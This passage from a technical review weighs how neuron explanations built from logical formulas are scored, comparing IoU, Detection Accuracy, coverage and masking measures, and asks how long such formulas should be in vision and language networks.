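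- 28 respond to things that look alike but have unrelated names. One formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the neuron seems to detect vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label.
- 10 respond to a narrower version of a labelled concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The rails neuron is good evidence for longer formulas, because nobody would guess "rails" from "cradle" alone. But a person had to work out what the three concepts have in common. The exercise also had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether people would have understood the neurons less well from shorter formulas or from the images alone.

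The proportions also depend on how much of a neuron's activation range the inspectors consider. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons across their full range of activation, not just the top 0.5%, and counted a neuron as polysemantic unless its formulas for all activation levels were related. About 85% were polysemantic by this standard, though the researchers caution that such judgements are subjective.

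Mu and Andreas's appendix also gives a category for each neuron from 0 to 39, so we can check whether the categories and scores agree. The table shows averages over 32 of these neurons.

| Mu and Andreas's category | Neurons | IoU, one concept | IoU, up to three | IoU, up to ten | Rise from one to ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look alike, related names | 13 | 0.073 | 0.107 | 0.122 | 68% |
| Look alike, unrelated names | 9 | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.079 | 83% |
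| Polysemantic | 10 | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.081 | 80% |

Neurons with related names score highest at every length, so IoU tracks something that people recognise. But it doesn't separate neurons that detect one unnamed thing from those that detect several unrelated things. The increase in IoU with length is no more informative, since it is large in all three groups. There are too few neurons to read much into the differences between 68%, 80% and 83%.

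As with neuron 16, a higher score for a polysemantic neuron isn't necessarily misleading. The reader learns more about what activates the neuron, though not why the same neuron responds to all of those things.

### Accuracy when the neuron fires

Mu and Andreas measured the whole network's accuracy on the inputs for which each neuron was active. In vision, the network was more accurate when neurons with a higher IoU were active. The correlation was 0.31 for formulas of up to ten concepts and weaker for shorter ones.

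IoU predicts accuracy better as formulas grow, which is the paper's best evidence that length adds something real. If the extra concepts had only fitted noise, we would expect IoU to predict accuracy less well. Still, a correlation of 0.31 means IoU accounts for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy between neurons.

The type of scene could also produce the correlation. Suppose photographs of poolrooms are easy to classify and pool tables are easy to label. A neuron that fires on pool tables would then have a high IoU and high accuracy, even if we learned nothing new from its formula. The correlation also compares different neurons at the same maximum length, so it doesn't show whether a longer formula explains a given neuron better than a shorter one.

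In the language-inference network, the correlation was −0.60 for formulas of up to three concepts, so the network tended to be less accurate when neurons with a higher IoU were active. Mu and Andreas explain that deciding whether one sentence follows from another takes more than spotting a few words, so a neuron that a simple rule describes well is probably relying on a shortcut. The negative correlation was clearest for short formulas, which they attribute to these formulas capturing the simplest rules.

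This explanation is plausible, and other researchers had already found that such models use shortcuts. But if we take a positive correlation as evidence that neurons detect meaningful things and a negative one as evidence that they use shortcuts, we can't use accuracy to test whether IoU measures understanding. Mu and Andreas conclude that the relationship depends on which concepts the search can use.

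Firing rates may also explain part of the negative correlation. Unlike the vision masks, the language masks vary in size. A neuron that fires on most pairs will overlap heavily with any formula that is true of most pairs.

According to the paper's appendix, only about 80 of the 1,024 language neurons fired often enough for the analysis. For 17 of them, the best single concept was a singular noun in the premise, and for another 14 it was a singular noun in the hypothesis. Most English sentences contain a noun, so these labels reveal very little, even though several of them score highly.

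Mu and Andreas illustrate their results with four language neurons. Neuron 473 has by far the highest IoU of the four, at 0.586. Its formula is true when the premise contains a noun and the hypothesis doesn't contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". They mark this neuron "unclear". The others have much lower scores but clearer formulas:

| Neuron | Mu and Andreas's description | IoU |
|---|---|---|
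| 473 | unclear | 0.586 |
| 15 | words such as "sitting" appear only in the hypothesis | 0.239 |
| 870 | sensitive to gender, such as "man" in the premise but not the hypothesis | 0.123 |
| 99 | the two sentences share most of their words | 0.118 |

If neurons that fire often tend to have both high IoUs and low accuracy, that could make the correlation negative even if they rely on shortcuts no more than other neurons do. Comparing only neurons with similar firing rates would show how much of the −0.60 correlation remains.

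### Using formulas to change predictions

Mu and Andreas also used formulas to find inputs on which the network would fail. The neurons they studied feed directly into the final layer, where each neuron has a weight for each possible answer. These weights show which neurons push the network towards an answer, and the formulas suggest what to change in the input.

For example, the neuron for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" has a large weight for the scene "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, the network's answer changed to "grotto". Another neuron, which contributes to "clean room", also detects ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room".

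The vision edits used formulas of up to three concepts. Their success depended on the example and on the size and position of the pasted object. The igloo edit worked quite reliably, but pasting a cradle into a street to get "fire escape" was less reliable. Very small pasted objects usually left the original answer unchanged.

One neuron in the language network fires when the hypothesis contains "nobody" and pushes the network towards "contradiction". In one example, the premise was that three women were preparing a meal in a kitchen. Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking." This could be true or false given the premise, so the right answer is "neutral", but the network answered "contradiction". In two of the four language examples, the edit changed the right answer but the network didn't change its answer.

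These edits are stronger evidence than a high IoU, because each one tests a prediction that could have failed. The swimming-hole example also supports using formulas instead of single concepts, because only the "NOT blue" part of the formula gives a reason to change the water's colour.

However, the edits don't show that formulas with higher scores are more useful. Mu and Andreas present individual handmade examples without reporting a success rate. Most of the edits also use just one concept from the formula, such as "igloo" or "nobody". A direct test would make edits from formulas of one, three and ten concepts for the same neurons, and compare how often they worked.

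The edits also don't isolate the neuron's role. Making the water blue led several other networks trained on the same photographs to answer "grotto" too, and those networks don't contain this neuron. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the networks learned a bias in the training data. Many neurons may respond to such a bias, so changing the water's colour could change the answer without this neuron playing a large part. Mu and Andreas warn against treating formulas as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

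### Why almost every neuron gets its own formula

By length three, almost every vision formula belongs to only one neuron. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence of "significant specialization in neuron function", but assigning labels at random shows that the evidence is weak.

At length one, the 512 neurons share about 196 labels, and only about 82 neurons (16%) have a label to themselves.

If we gave each neuron one of the 1,105 concepts at random, the labels would look more specialised than the actual ones, because about 79% of the labels in use would belong to only one neuron, compared with 42%. At length three, the actual share is 97%, and we would get the same share by assigning formulas at random from a pool of 8,500, a tiny fraction of those the search can choose from.

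Many of the unique formulas are also similar. "Sink OR toilet OR bathtub" is the explanation for three neurons, and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" is the explanation for two others. These count as two different explanations, although both suggest bathrooms. As the limit on formula length rises, neurons that still share a formula can get different ones because of an extra object or exclusion, even if they do much the same thing.

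The language neurons follow the same pattern. The share of unique explanations rose from 39% at length one to 86% at length three, 96% at length five and 100% at length ten. Two of the shared three-concept formulas require that the premise and hypothesis have no more than half their words in common and that "outside" isn't in the hypothesis. They differ only in whether the singular noun is in the premise or the hypothesis.

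Neurons with the same mask would get the same formula, so unique formulas aren't completely automatic. They show that the neurons' masks differ, but not that the neurons have different functions.

### High scores for activity with no clear meaning

La Rosa and colleagues found that the highest IoUs can belong to the least informative formulas. They divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges using k-means clustering, which groups similar values. They then searched for the best formula of up to three concepts for each range. The table shows the results for the last layer of a ResNet-18.

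| Activation range | Average IoU | Share of formulas that are default labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

Default labels are formulas such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", which combine common colours or add a broad concept such as sky. The same few labels recur across many neurons. La Rosa and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks and found default labels in every range. They concluded that the search returns these labels when activations are random.

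So the activation range with the highest score is also the one where the formulas are least informative about the neurons. Results from a DenseNet-161 show that this is linked to activations near zero rather than to low activations in general. In the DenseNet layer studied, activations can be negative, so values near zero fall in the middle range. In that range, 95% of the formulas were default labels and the average IoU was 0.26, compared with 0.14 in the lowest activation range and 0.11 in the highest.

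The size of the mask helps explain these high scores. Suppose that a neuron's mask covers a share *p* of all locations and a formula covers a share *q*. If the two are unrelated, they will overlap by chance on a share *pq*, so

IoU = pq / (p + q − pq)

La Rosa and colleagues report that formulas for the lowest range cover 54% of the neuron's activity in that range, and that the neuron is in that range at 34% of the locations those formulas cover. Two unrelated sets that cover 34% and 54% of all pixels would give the same percentages. By the equation, their IoU would be 0.26, close to the reported 0.27. These mask sizes are an inference, but a score this high doesn't require any connection between the neuron and the concepts.

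The equation also explains why the labels are so broad. For a given mask, the chance score always rises with *q*. If a neuron's activity is unrelated to the concepts, the highest-scoring formula is therefore the one that covers the most pixels. Joining three common colours with OR covers many pixels.

Chance matters much less for the masks that Mu and Andreas used in vision. When a mask covers 0.5% of pixels, an unrelated formula has an expected IoU of at most 0.005, even if it covers every pixel. La Rosa and colleagues found an average IoU of 0.08 for three-concept formulas on these masks, at least 16 times the chance level. That is much better evidence that the neuron and the formula are related than an IoU of 0.27 in the lowest range.

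La Rosa and colleagues argue that mask size can't fully explain which labels the search returns. When they took equally large ranges from the top and bottom of the activations, the search returned different types of label for each. This is good evidence that strong and weak activations relate to the concepts differently.

Activity with a default label can still be important. Masking the activations in the lowest range changed 9.7% of the network's predictions, compared with 12.9% for the top 0.5% of activations. The network apparently uses the low-range activity for something, but we can't tell what from a formula that names three colours.

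### Chance matches, missing concepts and untested exclusions

The most harmful way a formula can mislead is by including a concept that raises the IoU because of a coincidence in the probing data. The search tries so many candidates that it will sometimes pick up such concepts. The risk is highest when a concept is rare or the neuron fires at few locations.

The formula for the "nobody" neuron, for example, excludes pairs with "hair" in the premise. This exclusion could be a real feature of the neuron, or the neuron may just have been inactive on a few pairs that mentioned hair. The IoU doesn't distinguish between the two. If the exclusion is a coincidence, readers will make wrong predictions about new sentences, and the extra detail may make them more confident in those predictions.

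Counting pixels can make vision data look more plentiful than they are. One photograph of a rare scene supplies thousands of pixels with the same label, but those pixels are not independent tests.

Long formulas can also list fragments of a concept that has no label, as with the vertical rails. Mu and Andreas concluded that neuron 14, whose formula is "boxing ring OR corral OR bleachers", detects fences or horizontal lines. Each fragment covers some real activity, so the rise in IoU isn't spurious, and together the fragments can suggest a concept that no single label would.

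Reading the list literally could lead to wrong predictions. A reader would expect the rails neuron to fire for a cradle with solid sides, and might not expect it to fire for a balcony railing. The formula also looks much like one for a polysemantic neuron, and the two kinds of neuron have similar scores. To tell them apart, researchers could label the suspected concept in the probing dataset and search again. If "vertical rail" scored higher than the whole list, the items on the list were probably parts of one concept.

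Finally, a formula can contain an exclusion that no data test. La Rosa and Gilpin compare two formulas for the same neuron:

- Beam search: (ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room
- Exact search: (flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit

The formulas differ only for a ball pit in a dining room, where the first is false and the second is true. The dataset contains no such case, so both formulas have the same IoU. It does contain flowers in dining rooms, so it can be used to test that part of the exclusion.

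The first formula suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but there is no evidence for this. IoU gives no reason to choose either formula, but La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second because it applies the exclusion only to flowers. The second is a safer description of the data, although it also implies, without a test, that the neuron would fire for a ball pit in a dining room.

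An untested exclusion is harmless unless someone treats it as a finding about the neuron or applies the formula to images where the excluded combination occurs. It is easier to detect than a chance match, because researchers can check whether the concepts ever overlap in the dataset. If they don't, researchers could paste a ball pit into a photograph of a dining room to see how the neuron responds to the combination.

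## Can another score judge short and long formulas fairly?

A fair score would rise when an added concept improves the description of a neuron and fall when it only makes the description longer. Makinwa and colleagues proposed Detection Accuracy for this purpose, and it rates single concepts above formulas for about half of the neurons they studied. But it doesn't count activity that the formula misses, so a formula can get a perfect score while explaining very little of the neuron's activity.

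### What Detection Accuracy measures

Detection Accuracy is the share of an explanation's occurrences on which the neuron fires. Makinwa and colleagues count these occurrences by image:

Detection Accuracy = images in which the neuron's mask overlaps the formula / images that contain the formula

Detection Accuracy counts an image as a detection if the neuron fires on even one pixel of what its explanation describes. If ten photographs contain water and the neuron fires somewhere on the water in eight of them, "water" has a Detection Accuracy of 0.8. The score is designed to measure how consistently a neuron responds to its explanation, rather than how accurately it traces the outline.

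They kept the explanations that IoU had selected and compared each neuron's best single concept with its formula of length three.

| Network | Single concept has the higher Detection Accuracy | Length-three formula has the higher Detection Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 56.5% | 43.2% |
| AlexNet | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 53.8% | 45.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | 56.5% | 42.8% |

The remaining neurons are ties. The formula had the higher IoU for nearly every neuron in all four networks. When Makinwa and colleagues raised the formula length from one to ten in the ResNet-18, mean Detection Accuracy generally fell while mean IoU rose. They conclude that if a longer formula has a higher Detection Accuracy, the increase must come from real value, not length.

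That conclusion is too strong, because a coin toss would also split the neurons about evenly, and a score that subtracted a point for every concept would also fall with length. The fall partly reflects the search, which maximised IoU and did nothing to keep Detection Accuracy high. If an exact search had maximised Detection Accuracy instead, the best score could not have fallen as the length limit rose, for the same reason that the best IoU can't.

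OR probably causes much of the fall. It can raise the IoU by adding concepts on which the neuron fires less often than on the current formula. These additions cover more of the neuron's activity but usually lower Detection Accuracy.

### Does it track the network's accuracy?

Makinwa and colleagues also checked the two scores against the network's accuracy, which the search does not use. For each ResNet-18 neuron, they collected the images on which the neuron fires and the images that contain its explanation. They measured accuracy on the union and on the intersection of these two sets, and correlated both accuracies with the neuron's score.

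The table gives the results, including those for two modified searches that use Detection Accuracy.

| Explanations | Detection Accuracy, union | Detection Accuracy, intersection | IoU, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single concept by IoU | 0.362 | 0.580 | 0.037 |
| Length-three formula by IoU | 0.329 | 0.488 | 0.116 |
| Detection Accuracy chooses the formula | 0.225 | 0.360 | 0.037 |
| Detection Accuracy only stops the search | 0.341 | 0.533 | −0.055 |

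For the standard explanations in the first two rows, Detection Accuracy predicts the network's accuracy much better than IoU does. Makinwa and colleagues take this to mean that Detection Accuracy better reflects how the concepts contribute to correct predictions. They also found that its correlation with the network's accuracy generally weakens as formulas get longer, while IoU's strengthens.

As with Mu and Andreas's correlation between IoU and accuracy, differences between types of scene could explain this, because the network is probably accurate on the scenes its neurons respond to most consistently. We also can't learn whether a short or a long formula is better for any one neuron by comparing different neurons.

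### Using Detection Accuracy in the search

The first modified search still kept the formulas with the highest IoU in the beam, but it chose the explanation from among them by Detection Accuracy. It stopped when Detection Accuracy no longer improved. It returned a single concept for 438 of the 512 neurons (86%), because the concepts on which neurons fire most consistently tend to be selected in the first round.

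Both correlations with accuracy dropped, to 0.225 on the union and 0.360 on the intersection. Makinwa and colleagues concluded that Detection Accuracy should not be used to choose explanations this way. The result also shows that brevity alone doesn't make the correlation high. Most of these explanations are single concepts, like those of Network Dissection, but their correlation on the intersection is far below the 0.580 for the single concepts with the highest IoU.

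In the second search, IoU chose the best formula at each length, and Detection Accuracy only decided when to stop:

1. Find the single concept with the highest IoU and record its Detection Accuracy.
2. Find the best formula by IoU with one more concept.
3. If its Detection Accuracy is higher than the best so far, keep it and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and return the previous formula.

This removes the need to fix a maximum length in advance. It gave 245 neurons (48%) a single concept and the rest formulas of varying length. For the intersection, the correlation between Detection Accuracy and network accuracy rose from 0.488 for formulas of length three to 0.533. The correlation for IoU fell from 0.116 to −0.055.

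Makinwa and colleagues see this as evidence that the rule gives each neuron an explanation of the right length. But they compare only searches for formulas, and the single concepts of Network Dissection do better still, at 0.580. By this test, the best rule would be to always stop at one concept. The gain over length three is also only 0.045, and part of it may be chance, since a correlation of about 0.5 across 512 neurons has a standard error of about 0.03.

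Their inspection of the 245 single concepts is more encouraging. For 179 of them, the single concept seemed to sum up what the items in the longer formula have in common, much as "red" does for neuron 32. For the other 66, the longer formulas simply did not raise Detection Accuracy. The inspectors knew which method had produced each explanation and did not test whether readers could predict the neurons better from the shorter explanations.

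The rule can also stop too soon. If the second concept lowers Detection Accuracy slightly and the third would have raised it a lot, the search never reaches the third. Makinwa and colleagues suggest allowing a small drop before stopping, but they didn't test this.

### Activity that the formula misses

Detection Accuracy depends only on the locations where the formula is true. Suppose a neuron is active at 100 locations, and a formula is true at only ten of them and nowhere else. Counted by location, the formula's Detection Accuracy is a perfect 1.0, even though it covers only a tenth of the neuron's active locations.

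La Rosa and colleagues measure the missing part separately as activation coverage, the share of the neuron's active locations that the formula covers. They also count Detection Accuracy by pixel instead of by image:

Detection Accuracy (by pixel) = hits / (hits + extras)

Activation coverage = hits / active locations

The table applies these measures to the invented water neuron, which is active at 100 of 20,000 locations.

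| Formula (invented counts) | Detection Accuracy by pixel | Activation coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.154 |
| water OR river | 0.212 | 0.550 | 0.180 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.313 | 0.500 | 0.238 |
| a rare concept at 10 locations, all active | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| a concept at every location | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.005 |

A search for the highest Detection Accuracy would pick the rare concept, and a search for the highest activation coverage would pick the one that is true everywhere. IoU combines the two measures. If D is Detection Accuracy by pixel and A is activation coverage, then

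IoU = 1 / (1/D + 1/A − 1)

So IoU is high only when both measures are high. If a formula has a higher IoU than a single concept for the same neuron, it must fit the mask more closely, with a higher D, a higher A, or both, so length alone does not raise IoU. A higher IoU does not show whether the closer fit justifies the extra words or holds on other data.

### One name, two definitions

In the ResNet-18, La Rosa and colleagues report an average Detection Accuracy of 0.15 for single concepts and 0.18 for formulas of length three. The earlier finding that Detection Accuracy generally falls with length used a different score of the same name, which counts images. La Rosa and colleagues call that score "sample coverage", and for the same explanations it fell from 0.58 to 0.53.

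The two versions differ most for scene labels, which cover every pixel of an image. If a neuron fires only on the bed in each photograph of a bedroom, "bedroom" scores 1.0 by image but low by pixel. Most of the single concepts in the ResNet-18 comparison are scenes, so counting by image gives single concepts an advantage.

The image and pixel versions also treat exclusions differently. The pixel version rises whenever the neuron fires less often on the removed pixels than on the original formula as a whole. The image version can rise only when the exclusion removes whole images. Suppose we add "AND NOT blue" to "water", and every photograph of water includes some water that isn't blue. The same number of photographs match the formula as before, and the number in which the neuron fires on the matching pixels can't rise. The image version therefore can't rise either, even if the exclusion removes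 thousands of pixels where the neuron doesn't fire.

This makes the image version poorly suited to judging formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which are meant to narrow down where in an image the neuron fires. The pixel version handles exclusions better, but it is biased against large concepts, because it lowers the score for every part of the bedroom that isn't the bed.

### Coverage and masking

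La Rosa and colleagues recommend reading several measures together because each has a weakness on its own. Besides IoU, Detection Accuracy by pixel, sample coverage and activation coverage, they use two more:

- Explanation coverage is the share of images in which the neuron fires where that activity overlaps the formula.
- Label masking tests what happens when the network sees only the parts of an image that match the formula, with everything else hidden. It compares the neuron's activations before and after, within the region where the neuron originally fired. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns have the same shape.

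The table gives the average for single concepts, then for formulas of length three. All values use masks of the top 0.5% of activations. The AlexNet and DenseNet-161 results each come from 50 random neurons.

| Measure | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.06 |
| Detection Accuracy by pixel | 0.15, 0.18 | 0.13, 0.11 | 0.15, 0.13 |
| Sample coverage | 0.58, 0.53 | 0.32, 0.22 | 0.52, 0.51 |
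| Activation coverage | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.07, 0.11 |
| Explanation coverage | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.25, 0.24 | 0.05, 0.09 |
| Label masking | 0.62, 0.57 | 0.27, 0.23 | 0.40, 0.42 |

In all three networks, IoU rises and sample coverage falls. The other measures don't change in a consistent direction, so the higher Detection Accuracy of formulas in the ResNet-18 isn't a general result. Most of the changes are also small compared with the variation between neurons. In the ResNet-18, for example, sample coverage falls by 0.05, while its standard deviation is about 0.26.

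The AlexNet results are hard to reconcile with those of Makinwa and colleagues, who found that the formula had the higher Detection Accuracy by image for 61% of AlexNet neurons. Here, the average of the same measure falls by almost a third. Both results could occur if many neurons gained a little and a few lost a lot, or if the sample of 50 neurons was unrepresentative.

A neuron's IoU can rise only if its D or A rises, but this rule doesn't hold for averages across neurons. That is why AlexNet's average D and average A can both fall while its IoU rises. Suppose that one neuron's single concept has a D of 0.24 and an A of 0.04, and another's has a D of 0.04 and an A of 0.24. Both averages are 0.14, and each concept has an IoU of 0.036. If formulas brought D and A to 0.12 for both neurons, both averages would fall to 0.12, but each IoU would rise to 0.064.

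Something like this probably happened in AlexNet, where the standard deviation fell from 0.19 to 0.11 for activation coverage and from 0.10 to 0.07 for Detection Accuracy. The longer formulas seem to have replaced some labels that were much too broad or much too narrow, an improvement in fit that isn't visible in either average.

Label masking scores are hard to interpret, although label masking should be the most informative of these measures because it is the only one that changes the input. In the ResNet-18, single concepts overlap the neuron's activity in only 14% of the images where the neuron fires. Even if the similarity were 1 in all of those images, they would contribute only 0.14 to the average of 0.62. By the published definitions, at least 0.48 must come from images where the concept doesn't overlap the neuron's activity at all. One possible reason is that activations in this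 layer are never negative, so even unrelated patterns can have a fairly high cosine similarity. Cosine similarity also stays at 1 if hiding the rest of the image weakens all the activations by the same proportion.

High coverage can be just as misleading. Sample coverage reaches 0.96 and explanation coverage 0.99 for the weakest range of ResNet-18 activations, where the search mostly returns combinations of common colours. Broad labels score high on both measures because they apply to almost every image.

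### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested which of 18 scores fall when a label becomes too narrow or too broad. The 18 include precision and recall, the two measures that IoU combines. These are the statistical names for Detection Accuracy by location and activation coverage, respectively.

In their opening example, a neuron fires on the pets in a set of six photographs: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Precision is 1 for "dog", "cat" and "pet", so it can't rule out the labels that are too narrow. Recall is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", so it can't rule out the label that is too broad. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

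The two tests turn this example into a general procedure:

1. Take a neuron and the concept that describes it best.
2. For the missing-labels test, erase each of the concept's labels with a probability of one half. For the extra-labels test, add the concept to random inputs until it has about twice as many labels.
3. Calculate the score again. It should fall in both tests, because the altered labels describe the neuron less well.
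4. Count the share of neurons for which the score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A score passes if this share is above 90% in both tests, for real neurons and for simulated ones that match their concept perfectly. The real neurons came from eight settings, including image classifiers, bird-recognition models and two versions of the language model GPT-2. The table gives averages over these settings.

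| Score | Missing labels: share of neurons whose score falls | Extra labels: share of neurons whose score falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | fails |
| AUC as used by INVERT | 52.8% | 99.99% | fails |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |

The only other scores that passed were cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and F1. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU, and switching to it would not change which formula a search returns.

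Precision and recall fail because of how they are defined. Erasing half of the labels at random removes about half of the hits and half of the extras, so precision stays about the same. It falls slightly for nearly half of the neurons, but only by chance. Recall can't fall when labels are added, because the formula keeps all of its hits.

IoU falls in the missing-labels test because the neuron's active locations stay in the denominator. With *h* hits, *e* extras and *a* active locations, erasing half the labels changes the score from h / (a + e) to about h / (2a + e), which is always lower. The drop is small if the concept covers far more locations than the neuron's mask, because *e* then makes up most of both denominators.

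The AUC used by Bykov and colleagues fails because most concepts are rare. Erasing half of a rare concept's labels moves a few images into the very large group without the concept, which barely changes the comparison between the groups. This fits their results on ADE20K, where two-concept formulas reached an AUC of nearly 1 while covering very little of the neuron's strong activity.

The human raters in Network Dissection saw only the images on which a neuron was most active, so Oikarinen and colleagues treat the raters' judgements as close to recall. Such raters could accept "animal" for the pet neuron, because every image they saw would show an animal. The 71% of labels they accepted may therefore include some that are too broad.

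Because random labels may not resemble real mistakes, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. IoU still fell for 92% of neurons with the narrower labels and nearly 100% with the broader ones.

The overall result slightly overstates how well IoU does. Oikarinen and colleagues had no independent way to know the right concept for neurons in hidden layers, so they used the concept with the highest IoU. IoU then fell for almost all of these neurons in both tests. In the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, where the right concepts were known, it fell for only 57% of neurons in the missing-labels test.

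### Why passing the tests doesn't settle the question of length

Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient. This matters especially for long formulas, because the extra-labels test adds labels at random, while a beam search keeps the best of many thousands of additions.

Random additions lower the IoU because they add far too few hits, but the search selects concepts that add enough hits to raise it. IoU can therefore pass the extra-labels test and still rise with nearly every concept the search adds.

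Switching to another score that passes would not prevent this. Pearson correlation has the advantage of using the neuron's actual activations instead of a mask with an arbitrary threshold. But if a search maximised it, its best value couldn't fall as formulas got longer either. Correlation would be more useful for judging formulas that a search had chosen by IoU, though the two scores are not fully independent.

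Oikarinen and colleagues come closer to a direct test by using neurons whose meaning is known, such as the output neuron for a class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate concept and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives almost 0, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67. Precision did almost as well as IoU even though it fails the missing-labels test, so a score with a known bias can still identify the right concept when the alternatives are mostly unrelated to the neuron.

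The candidates were classes, broader categories, bird features and words, not formulas that a search had fitted to each neuron. To test how scores treat short and long formulas, researchers could build neurons that respond to known formulas, such as "bed OR sofa", and add some noise. They could then check whether each score ranks the true formula above longer ones that a search has fitted to the noise.

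## How can formula length be limited or penalised?

Allowing longer formulas can never lower the best available score, whichever score a search maximises. Researchers who want short formulas therefore have to limit length separately, either by capping the number of concepts or by adding a penalty for each one. Most use a cap, usually of three concepts.

### Fixed limits

Mu and Andreas limited formulas in vision to ten concepts because the mean IoU levelled off there. This criterion considers only the score, and a reader might lose track of a formula much sooner. In language inference, the same criterion would have given a limit above 30.

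Makinwa and colleagues fixed formula length at three concepts, citing Mu and Andreas, and La Rosa and Gilpin did the same in 2025. However, Mu and Andreas's main vision analysis allows ten. They did use three-concept formulas for their image edits and, for clarity, in a figure of examples.

In their 2026 paper on exact search, La Rosa and Gilpin limit formula length because long explanations would not help users understand a neuron. A low limit also keeps their search practical, because formulas get harder to rule out early as the limit rises. In an example from their slides, "dog OR white" has two extras at locations with only one label. If the limit allows one more concept, the search must allow for two to eight such extras in the finished formula. If it allows two more, the range is three to 13. With a wider range, the search can safely discard fewer formulas.

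Beam search is fast enough that computing time alone does not justify limiting formulas to a length of three. La Rosa and Gilpin timed their version on data with 847 concepts, using maximum lengths from three to 20 and beam widths from five to 20. It never took more than 0.42 minutes per neuron. An earlier method slowed from 0.62 minutes at length three to 25 minutes at length 20, which is still feasible for a small sample of neurons.

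A cap also applies the same limit to every neuron. A limit of three barely affects the IoU of neuron 0 but excludes more than half of the rise in IoU for neuron 16. Makinwa and colleagues raised this objection when they proposed using Detection Accuracy to decide when to stop lengthening a formula.

### How many concepts can people use?

La Rosa and Gilpin's claim about long explanations is plausible, but their 2026 paper doesn't test it. In their 2025 paper's user study, people rated explanations from several methods, all limited to three concepts, so the ratings don't show how people would have coped with ten.

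The rating scheme would also have been lenient towards long lists, because a concept counted as "aligned" if it appeared in at least some of the neuron's activation masks. Ten places could each pass this test even if nobody could say what they had in common.

Harth (2022), in *Understanding Individual Neurons of ResNet Through Improved Compositional Formulas*, had two people predict where a neuron would be active, which is normally the formula's job. After 40 minutes of training, they drew masks by hand on 60 new images. They did this for four neurons in total and outscored the computed formulas on all four, by about 27% on average. For half of the neurons, they could also see where the formula was true, though not the formula itself, but this didn't seem to help them.

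Afterwards, they described each neuron in at most two sentences. One description mentioned "the front left pocket of a pool table", and another, clothes hanging vertically. Both are short, but they depend on position and orientation, which the dataset's labels don't record. For neurons like these, a better concept would probably help readers more than a fourth or fifth concept from the existing list.

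Two people and four neurons are too few to establish much, and neither person read a formula. Harth's view that a formula of length ten may be less useful than one of length three, despite its higher IoU, is therefore also a judgement. To test it, researchers could give people formulas of one, three and ten concepts for the same neurons and compare how well the people predict each neuron's activity in new images. If predictions stopped improving beyond some length, that length would be a defensible limit.

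### What the count leaves out

Any limit on length assumes that each concept adds roughly the same amount of complexity. Operators and vocabulary can both break this assumption.

In Mu and Andreas's language task, the NEIGHBORS operator counts as one term although it stands for five words. For example, this is their explanation of neuron 133, where every word refers to the hypothesis:

NEIGHBORS(couch) OR inside OR home OR indoors OR eating

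The formula has length five, but written out in full it would have nine words. Readers also can't tell from the formula which five words NEIGHBORS stands for. But five words related to "couch" are easier to remember than five unrelated ones, so counting them as five might exaggerate the effort of reading them.

Harth added three operators to the usual AND, OR and AND NOT. They work on the network's own 7 × 7 grid of activations instead of enlarging it to the size of the labels:

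- "A WITH B" keeps the cells of A if B appears anywhere in the same image.
- "A CLOSE TO B" keeps the cells of A that have B within about two cells.
- "EXPAND(A)" adds any cell that has at least three neighbours in A.

EXPAND doesn't add to a formula's length. Each concept can appear with or without it, so there are eight times as many formulas of length three. Harth also defines "A CLOSE B" to mean that A is close to B or B is close to A. This counts as two concepts, but would count as four if written out.

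The new operators raised the average score, as we should expect from a larger set of candidate formulas. Harth argues that the operators are intuitive enough to help people understand neurons. That could be true, but the higher score isn't evidence for it. The fit also remained poor. Harth points out that if a formula's mask and a neuron's mask are the same size, an IoU of 0.1 means that more than 80% of the formula's positive predictions are wrong.

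An open vocabulary can shorten a formula by moving its complexity into the concepts. In La Rosa and Gilpin's 2025 method, users type in whatever concepts they like, and a segmentation model marks them in the images. A user could add "vertical rail" and perhaps replace "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" with that single concept. The shorter formula would be better for the reader, but it wouldn't mean that the neuron had become simpler.

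Users can also revise the list after seeing the formulas and rerun the search. Someone who tries several lists and keeps the one with the best scores has searched many more formulas than the final list suggests, even though the formula is still only three concepts long. To judge how impressive a score is, we would need to know about the discarded lists too.

Revising the list can also change which pixels the existing concepts cover. Users sort their concepts into groups, such as objects or colours, and the model gives each pixel exactly one concept from each group. If "vertical rail" joins the list of objects, it can take pixels away from "fire escape", so the same formula can pick out different pixels and get a different IoU. Adding a concept can therefore lower the best available score, which can't happen when the existing labels stay fixed.

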